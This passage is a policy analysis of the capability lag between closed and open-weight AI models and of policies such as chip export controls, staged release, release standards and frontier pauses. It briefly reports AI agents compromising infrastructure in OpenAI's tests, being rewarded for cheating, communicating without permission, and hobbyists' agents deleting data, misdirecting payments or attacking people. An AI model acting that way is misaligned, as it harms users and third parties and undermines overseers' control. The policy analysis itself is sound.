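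Cost also limits the advantage. At AISI's prices, examining 1,000 software packages with 100 million tokens each would cost about $85,000 with Claude Opus 4.6 and $1,190 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Defenders have to look everywhere because an attacker needs only one flaw. Large companies can pay the difference, but many small ones and most volunteer projects can't.

Many organisations also act too slowly to benefit from a better model. The Next Web reports that Henry Papadatos of SaferAI considers the defensive benefits of open models overstated, because hospitals cannot change tactics in a week as ransomware crews can. The same problem applies to closed models. A hospital can use a model to find a flaw in an hour, but staff still have to test the repair on equipment that patients depend on.

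Much of the protection consists of long-established security practices. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* recommends isolating systems that run outside code, giving each account only the access it needs and using credentials that soon expire. These measures give an organisation some protection even against an agent that runs on a better model than the organisation's own.

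For many careless accidents, it makes no difference whether defenders have a stronger model than the agent's. No defender is there to stop an agent from deleting its owner's photographs or paying the wrong supplier. A volunteer attacked in an agent's blog post still has to deal with it, even with the best model available.

### Whom does withholding delay?

Keeping a model's weights private delays some people more than others. Commey's model gives sophisticated attackers and ordinary defenders separate waiting times before they can get an adequate substitute. Each group finds substitutes at a rate λ per year, which adds up all its routes, such as theft, distillation, resellers and foreign releases. The average wait is 1/λ, and the chance of still having no substitute after t years is e^(−λt). If the model would be worth q to a group, publishing it now instead of withholding it raises that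 group's expected capability at time t by

q × e^(−λt)

In Commey's illustrative baseline, attackers wait an average of 1.05 years for a substitute for a withheld model (λ = 0.95), and defenders wait 1.43 years (λ = 0.70). After a year of withholding, 39% of attackers and 50% of defenders would still have no substitute, so publishing the model would help defenders more if it were equally useful to both. The result reverses when defenders find substitutes faster than attackers: with λ = 0.2 for attackers and 1.5 for defenders, publication would help attackers 3.7 times as much as defenders.

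Commey treats opportunistic attackers separately. They make little effort to find a substitute, so their λ is close to zero and publication gives them almost the full benefit. Careless owners mean no harm, but like these attackers, they do not steal weights or train a copy, so withholding a model delays them for as long as it lasts. This delay applies only to abilities that closed providers block, such as advanced hacking, because careless owners can already buy access to the rest.

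The model can also estimate whether defenders with early access will be ready in time. Suppose they put protections in place at a rate μ per year, and the weights become public after τ years. The chance that they finish before the attackers find a substitute and before publication is

P = μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

The table uses Commey's baseline of μ = 2.5, which means protections take about five months on average to put in place. It treats the lag as the early-access window and sets λ to zero for careless owners.

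| Lag | Defenders ready before sophisticated attackers | Defenders ready before careless owners |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 42% | 46% |
| 4 months | 50% | 57% |
| 7 months | 63% | 77% |
| 12 months | 70% | 92% |

With these values, extending the lag from four months to a year helps much more against careless owners than against attackers, who often find another route in the meantime. If defenders needed two years on average and attackers three months, a one-year window would succeed only 11% of the time, and even an unlimited window would succeed no more than 11.1% of the time.

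Nobody has measured these rates. Commey also compares four policies (controlled access, early access for selected defenders, open weights with safeguards and open weights with minimal restrictions) across 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Open weights with safeguards came out best in 43.6% of combinations and controlled access in 18.3%. But the figure for controlled access fell to 7.7% with a narrower range of assumptions and rose to 32.3% with a wider one, so the percentages are weak evidence of which policy is right. Controlled access did best where casual misuse was severe and sophisticated attackers were slow to find substitutes.

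The model also assumes that attackers and defenders find substitutes independently. In practice, a single release, such as Kimi K3, reaches both on the same day, and the advantage goes to whoever can use it first. Hugging Face had servers and engineers ready, but a small hospital is unlikely to have the hardware Kimi K3 needs.

### Learning from supervised failures

Failures at a frontier company could show everyone else what to prepare for, which would make the lag more valuable. But somebody has to recognise the failure and publish it early enough for others to act. OpenAI called the Hugging Face incident a "warning shot" and expects open-source models to reach comparable abilities soon. It disclosed its role on 21 July and published its full report on 26 August. Ten weeks later, Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro. No public test shows whether that model could do what OpenAI's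 internal model did.

Some of the lessons apply directly to careless owners. The agents caused the most trouble when they had tasks they could not solve, plenty of time and no safe way to give up. A reckless owner who gives an agent an open-ended goal and leaves it running creates similar conditions. Developers of open-weight models can train them to stop and report an impossible task, and harnesses can limit how long an agent keeps trying.

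OpenAI's tests, like home-built agents, also lacked the harness and instructions that ChatGPT normally uses. In a later evaluation, adding them made the model more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure. The failures in those tests may therefore be a better guide to how a hobbyist's agent would behave than to how ChatGPT behaves in ordinary use.

Other causes were specific to OpenAI. Its training had sometimes rewarded agents for cheating, and OpenAI suspects that practising authorised teamwork led them to communicate without permission. An open-weight model trained differently may fail in ways that OpenAI's models never did. Hobbyists also rarely run hundreds of agents with such large budgets, so they may not see this kind of behaviour.

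Deliberate testing is a more reliable way to learn of new abilities early than accidents, which staff may overlook. AISI says the large jumps in hacking ability in April 2026 prompted international warnings to prepare, about three months before Kimi K3's release. AISI now describes the lag as "advance notice" of when such abilities will be available without a closed developer's protections.

### Adapting to use

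Optimists reply that institutions adapt to how people use AI, not to what a model can do in a test. If organisations adopt AI as gradually as Narayanan and Kapoor expect, a company can watch an agent make small mistakes and learn which permissions it should have. Society then has the lag plus the time a new ability takes to come into common use in which to adapt.

Another essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute accepts that AI poses misuse risks but argues that extraordinary government intervention has extremely serious drawbacks. Nuclear nonproliferation has needed a treaty, international inspections, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation. It was enforceable partly because weapons depend on enriched uranium, and published weights have no comparable bottleneck.

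Evidence from personal agents gives the optimists some support. OpenClaw owners on OpenRouter still made little use of Kimi K3.1 Pro a month after its weights were released. But hobbyists can adopt a new tool much faster than institutions can respond, as happened with OpenClaw.

The reply is strongest for harms that grow with the number of users. Banks, software projects and owners can change their habits as small accidents accumulate, and the first accidents are unlikely to be ruinous. The reply is much weaker for an agent that breaks into a hospital or that nobody can shut down, because the first serious use may be a disaster. Defenders have to prepare for what a model can do before anyone has used it to cause that kind of harm.

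## Which policies would keep or widen the gap, and at what cost?

Chip export controls are the policy most likely to widen the capability lag in 2027, though probably by only a few months. Export controls on weights are too late once a developer has published the weights, and discouraging American companies from using Chinese models hardly affects the lag. The lag would shrink if closed developers slowed down and open developers did not.

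### Chip export controls

Training a leading model takes thousands of advanced chips, and most of the best are designed in America. The United States already required a licence to sell them to Chinese companies, so some of those companies rented them in other countries. KIberblick's *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (2026) cites a report that Nvidia chips abroad were decisive for Moonshot's Kimi K3. According to OODA Loop's *Moonshot AI plans larger model despite US chip restrictions*, Moonshot trained K3 partly on Blackwell chips, Nvidia's most advanced.

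A Commerce Department rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), has restricted such rentals since 19 November. It requires a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre if the supplier knows the centre will provide significant computing power to companies based in China or certain other countries. Data centres that already had such customers have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence. Suppliers also need a licence for most shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the department sees a high risk that chips will be diverted.

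KIberblick puts the limit at the computing power of about 750 Nvidia H100 chips or 330 of the newer B200s. That is tight. By a rough calculation, training Kimi K3 on 750 H100s would take about two years if Moonshot used 30 trillion training tokens, which is only a guess. Training takes about 6 × N × D operations, where N is the number of weights the model uses for each token (104 billion for Kimi K3) and D is the number of training tokens. That comes to about 1.9 × 10²⁵ operations, and a realistic speed for each H100 is 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second.

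The same 750 chips have enough memory for more than 30 copies of the finished model, so the limit restricts training much more than use. American hosts can keep serving Kimi models to anyone.

*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), a Reuters story carried by The Business Times, reports the first signs of delay. Insiders say Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its computing power abroad. Z.ai missed its planned November release of GLM-5.5. The chip rule was too new to explain that, and one insider partly blamed better defences against distillation, but the rule could push the release into 2027.

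A longer interval widens the lag because the lag grows every day until the next release. If each new model comes out ℓ months behind the frontier and the next one follows after I months, the average lag is

ℓ + I/2

With ℓ at two months, doubling the interval from six months to twelve raises the average from five months to eight.

That assumes no other developer releases comparable open-weight models. Amazon has no trouble getting American chips, and its open-weight Ergo trailed the frontier by about six months when it came out on 1 December. If Chinese developers fell far behind, the lag would soon depend on Amazon and other American companies, which the rule does not restrain.

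The rule has costs outside China too. The Business Times reports that Asian data centres are looking for American customers to replace Chinese ones. The rule also gives Chinese companies another reason to buy Chinese chips, which would eventually make American controls less effective.

Sceptics point out that years of chip controls did not stop Kimi K3. Fortune (2026) reported that many observers, including Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, had not expected a Chinese model to come so close to the best American ones for another six months. But K3's developer, Moonshot, had American chips, so K3 mainly shows that the controls leaked. GLM-5.4, which Z.ai released in November, is better evidence for the sceptics. It has 750 billion weights, and Z.ai says a new design lets it match models with two to three trillion. If that is true, developers can make up for some of the missing chips.

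### Blacklists, procurement bans and disclosure

American suppliers need a licence to sell to foreign organisations on the Commerce Department's Entity List. Stan's *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (2026) reports that a committee of US agencies approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese companies to the list, but the Trump administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing. Global Times' *US reportedly moves to hold off blacklisting DeepSeek* (2026) quotes China's foreign ministry accusing Washington of stretching the idea of national security to suppress Chinese companies.

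Listing DeepSeek could slow its next model by making chips, software and foreign partners harder to get. It would not stop Americans from downloading the models DeepSeek has already published. The slowdown might be small, since licence rules for advanced chips already cover Chinese companies that are not on the list.

The Pentagon keeps a separate list of what it considers Chinese military companies, which mainly affects its own purchasing. It added Alibaba in June 2026 (Frontado 2026, *US adds Alibaba, BYD and other Chinese tech champions*). Such procurement bans can keep a model out of sensitive government systems, but they don't restrict hobbyists, who don't sell to the Pentagon. The US government has also sent mixed messages. In September, Reuters found a federal website using an Alibaba model to search proposed regulations.

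In November, Reuters reported that officials were considering a milder measure, which would require American companies to state on their websites that they use Chinese AI models (carried by AsiaOne as *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*, 2026). Their example was Airbnb, whose customer service agent uses Alibaba's Qwen. The aim was to discourage such use without a ban that would anger industry or Beijing. It was unclear whether the idea had much support or would become a formal rule.

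Disclosure would change the lag only if it cost Chinese developers enough income to slow their research. Airbnb says it runs its Chinese models, all with published weights, only through American service providers. Alibaba may earn little from such use, so it would lose little if Airbnb switched.

John Moolenaar, who chairs the House select committee on China, welcomed the idea as a step towards managing the risks of Chinese open-weight models, which he says remain even when companies run them on their own servers. Customers and investigators would learn where the models are used. But the plan as reported would not cover a person who gives an unsupervised agent a bank card, and that person is very different from a company that answers to customers and lawyers.

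The plan also sorts models by nationality. AsiaOne lists Meta's Muse Glimmer, Nvidia's Nemotron and Reflection AI's Beam as American open-weight alternatives. A careless owner who moved from Qwen to one of these would still have a model that nobody can switch off.

### Export controls on weights

A government can require a licence to send a model's weights abroad. This makes sense for closed models, whose weights exist in a few guarded places. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have restricted exports of the largest closed models' weights while exempting open-weight models. The Commerce Department never enforced it and formally repealed it in the November chip rule.

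Khawam argues that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints, but not on weights that anyone can download. Controls on open weights would therefore have to apply before release. A Just Security article objects that developers would then need to check who their users are, which would destroy the core of open access.

A Tech Policy Press article argues for going further and banning open-weight models that fail a safety review. It quotes the usual reply that a ban would stop only legitimate American users while bad actors downloaded the model abroad, and compares this to the argument that gun laws disarm only the law-abiding. The comparison has some force for careless owners, many of whom would stop using a model if American hosts and download sites dropped it. But a ban would also burden everyone who used the model well, and a determined criminal would still get it.

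China could do more than the United States to widen the lag, because most of the leading open-weight developers are Chinese. In July 2026 Chinese officials met Alibaba, ByteDance and others to discuss limiting foreign access to the most advanced models, both open and closed, according to Fortune (2026). In October the Chinese government proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including large language models and agents.

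ChinaTechNews' *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) explains that the proposal covers transferring the technology or deploying it on foreign servers, but not foreigners' use of Chinese models through websites, apps and APIs. If Beijing withheld a strong model's weights, foreigners could still use the model, but it would in effect be closed.

So far Beijing does not seem to be using the controls this way. State-linked media announced on 22 October that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed the registration needed to release models openly and license them abroad. According to the same account, companies can continue "with their commercialization efforts as usual" (quoted in Stan 2026, *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use*).

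Trivium China (2026), a research firm that follows Chinese policy, says that cutting off new releases could ruin the global appeal of Chinese AI, but that an open-weight model as capable as Mythos could help foreigners attack China itself. K3.1 Pro's results on AISI's networks make the second risk more than hypothetical.

### Staged release

Developers can also create a delay by serving a new model before they publish its weights, as Z.ai did for about two weeks with GLM-5.3. Tse and colleagues recommend that developers consider this kind of gradual release.

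Two weeks is short compared with the time defenders need. With Commey's illustrative values, adding two weeks to a four-month lag raises the chance that defenders are ready before careless owners from 57% to only about 60%.

A developer may gain from delaying the release of a model's weights, since it is the model's only seller until then. Everyone else briefly loses some privacy and control, because they have to send their data to the developer or do without the model. A six-month wait would help defenders more but would also give a rival time to publish first. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, notes that competition and geopolitics discourage any single developer from holding back. If all the leading open-weight developers agreed to the same wait, none would fall behind the others, but the agreement would end if any one of them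 broke it.

A staging period is also worth more if defenders use it to prepare. A developer could give hospitals, browser makers and government testers early access while hobbyists waited. If it sold access to anyone during that period, the weights would still be released later, but defenders would have no head start over careless customers.

### Release standards

A release standard sets out what a developer should check before publishing a model and when not to publish it. Tse and colleagues' November 2026 framework sorts models into three zones. Developers may publish green models with ordinary precautions, should restrict or phase the release of yellow models, and should suspend the release of red ones.

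The zones depend on where people will use the model, who might cause harm with it, what it can do and how well society can absorb the damage. Tse and colleagues set the danger threshold lower for open-weight models because published weights reach everyone from beginners to well-funded teams. They also want developers to test a model before release by retraining it for harmful purposes, as an attacker might, and to judge it by what the retrained version can do.

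The framework also scales its checks to how a model compares with the closed frontier. A model that exceeds the frontier needs the most intensive evaluation and an outside audit, while one well below it needs only light measures. This is reasonable if closed models already make the same abilities easy to get, but closed providers filter cyberattacks, and their filters don't cover other developers' open-weight models. A developer that always stayed a year behind could also reach one fixed level of danger after another with only light checks. The framework's red lines, which do not move with the frontier, should prevent this if developers apply them.

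Good release standards could widen the lag in dangerous skills by holding back the few models that have those skills, but there is little evidence that they do. Zhang observes that government bodies regard restricting release as one of the strongest safeguards, yet nobody has a clear mechanism for deciding when to use it. OpenAI released its open-weight gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, although it had concluded that release could add new biological capabilities. Before the release, OpenAI found that the model scored only 1.2 percentage points below its closed frontier model on a test of practical biology knowledge.

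Testing takes time and money, which a large company can spare more easily than a university. The most serious objection to a voluntary standard is that it binds only those who accept it. Özcan and colleagues point out that one company can publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release. They would have evaluators agree on common tests and make how openly a model is released depend on its results. A standard that some developers ignored could still help if large hosts refused to serve models that had not taken the tests.

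### What happens when the frontier slows down

Slowing closed developers is often proposed as a safety measure in its own right. Its effect on the lag depends on how much open-weight developers rely on them. Suppose closed developers pause for d months before reaching a new ability, and open-weight developers lose a share s of that time because they have less to copy or learn from. If the lag was L, it becomes

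L − (1 − s) × d

The table uses a lag of four months and a pause of six.

| Who slows down | Lag for the new ability | Delay before open-weight models have it |
|---|---|---|
| Closed developers only; open-weight ones lose no time (s = 0) | Open-weight models get there two months first | None |
| Closed developers only; open-weight ones lose half the time (s = 0.5) | 1 month | 3 months |
| Both pause for six months | 4 months | 6 months |

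A pause by closed developers alone would remove the advance warning that defenders get of a new ability, though it never brings that ability to careless owners any sooner. If an open-weight model is the first to show an ability, defenders learn of it when everyone else does and have no better model to respond with. The closed companies could use the pause to improve their safeguards, but those would not apply to the open-weight model.

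A pause has a different effect on abilities that closed models already have. GPT-6.2 Astra has broken into AISI's well-secured test network, and a pause would not undo that. If open-weight developers also stopped for six months, defenders would gain the full six months. With Commey's values, extending the lag from four months to ten raises defenders' chance of being ready before careless owners from 57% to 88%.

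Anthropic's delay in pretraining its next model is a small example of a one-sided pause. Dario Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) that the company would put off the training by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (December 2026) that this would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days.

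If open-weight developers lost no time, the lag would therefore shrink by about three days from the 93 that Raschka measured at the start of December. One company's delay has little effect while its rivals continue, so it also gives the world little extra time.

Amodei also announced that Anthropic had paused general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. Holding back a finished model affects the lag differently from not training one. Open-weight models appear to catch up because the best public models stop improving, but distillers can't train on the withheld model's outputs, and Anthropic can still warn defenders about what the model can do or let them use it.

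A pause that binds both sides would have to include the leading Chinese developers, and each government would want proof that the other was complying. Inspectors could check large computing clusters, which are easier to count than downloaded files. The pause would mean six months without whatever medicine, science and business would have gained from better models. Its supporters have to argue that defenders would use the time well enough to justify that loss.

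### The case for open weights

Advocates of open weights object that the case for several of these measures includes the risks of publishing a model but leaves out the benefits. The most immediate benefit is competition. Any company can serve an open-weight model, which pushes prices down, and customers can switch providers without changing models. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) recommends that policymakers keep a healthy mix of open and proprietary models and drop export controls that do not achieve their aims. To deal with misuse, it recommends looking first to the firms that provide access to models, because they are often best placed to address it.

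Hospitals, law firms and others that cannot send private documents to another company can run an open-weight model on their own machines, even without an internet connection. Researchers need the weights for some work on how models function, because a programming interface gives them only the model's answers. Tse and colleagues add that open weights let outsiders check a developer's claims and let people adapt a model to languages and professions that large companies neglect. Open weights also help defenders, as they helped Hugging Face when closed providers' filters blocked its investigation.

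Nobody has a good figure for what open-weight AI is worth. Özcan and colleagues cite an estimate that open science adds €65 billion to €95 billion a year to the EU's economy, but open-weight AI is only a small and recent part of open science.

National independence has become a stronger argument since June 2026, when a US government order led Anthropic to take Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline for 18 days. R Street Institute's *Model Panic* argues that this helped Chinese open-weight developers and showed foreign customers that Washington can shut off American models. Lawfare reports that the Japanese company Sakana advertised its own model as free of export-control risk, and that even the American defence contractor Palantir urged customers to use open weights to "control their fate".

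A government that can cut off a reckless agent's access to a closed model can also cut off a foreign hospital's. Using this power makes closed models safer in one sense but less attractive to customers, and some of those who leave will move their agents to open-weight models, which nobody can withdraw.

However, open weights do not make a country fully independent. Another Lawfare article says that countries such as Malaysia see Chinese open-weight models as "something you can control", but compares the models to the cheap equipment that Chinese companies once used to enter foreign telephone networks. The model is free, but the chips, data centres and services around it are expensive and come from a few suppliers.

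The US government has responded to Chinese open-weight models partly by encouraging American ones. Özcan and colleagues noted growing support in the White House in 2025 for making the United States a leader in open weights. Amazon, Meta, Nvidia and Reflection AI now publish such models. Encouraging them could reduce dependence on China, but it works against preserving the lag. American developers can buy the best chips freely, so a serious effort by one of them could bring open-weight models closer to the frontier than Moonshot has.

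### The law in December 2026

No American law requires a developer to get permission before publishing a model's weights, and export rules do not restrict weights that are already public. A licensing law would face a constitutional challenge. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights count as speech and recommends building free-speech protections into any licensing system from the start.

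| Measure | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| US licences for chips in foreign data centres that serve Chinese companies | In force since 19 November; public comments open until 18 January |
| Adding DeepSeek to the US Entity List | Approved by a committee, then held back |
| Disclosure of Chinese models by US companies | Under discussion |
| Chinese export controls on AI models | Proposed in October; two developers have registered |
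| EU AI Act | Requires evaluations and incident reports for the riskiest general-purpose models, including open-weight ones |
| California's SB 53 | Requires large frontier developers to publish how they manage risks |

The European and Californian laws regulate a developer's own conduct. Neither forbids publishing a model simply because it is open, and neither applies to a hobbyist who downloads it.

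### Reducing the harm a given model can do

Chip controls, pauses and delayed releases change when a model becomes available. Other policies, such as having banks confirm large payments or training models to resist hijacking, change how much damage a model does once it is available. Filtering dangerous material out of the training data has some of both effects.

Policies that limit the damage keep working after open-weight models reach a dangerous level of capability. If chip controls delay that point from January to April, they provide only three months of protection. A bank's confirmation step protects its customers during those months and in the years after. It also protects them from careless owners of closed models, whom the lag does not restrain.

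The two kinds of policy can conflict. Tse and colleagues wrote their release standard with Z.ai, one of the Chinese companies that American chip rules are meant to slow. Chinese developers have less reason to share test results with Western governments that are trying to hold them back. Western testers learn most about a dangerous model if they can examine it before its weights are public. Blacklisting a developer might delay its next model by a few months but also make it less likely that anyone outside China tests that model before release.
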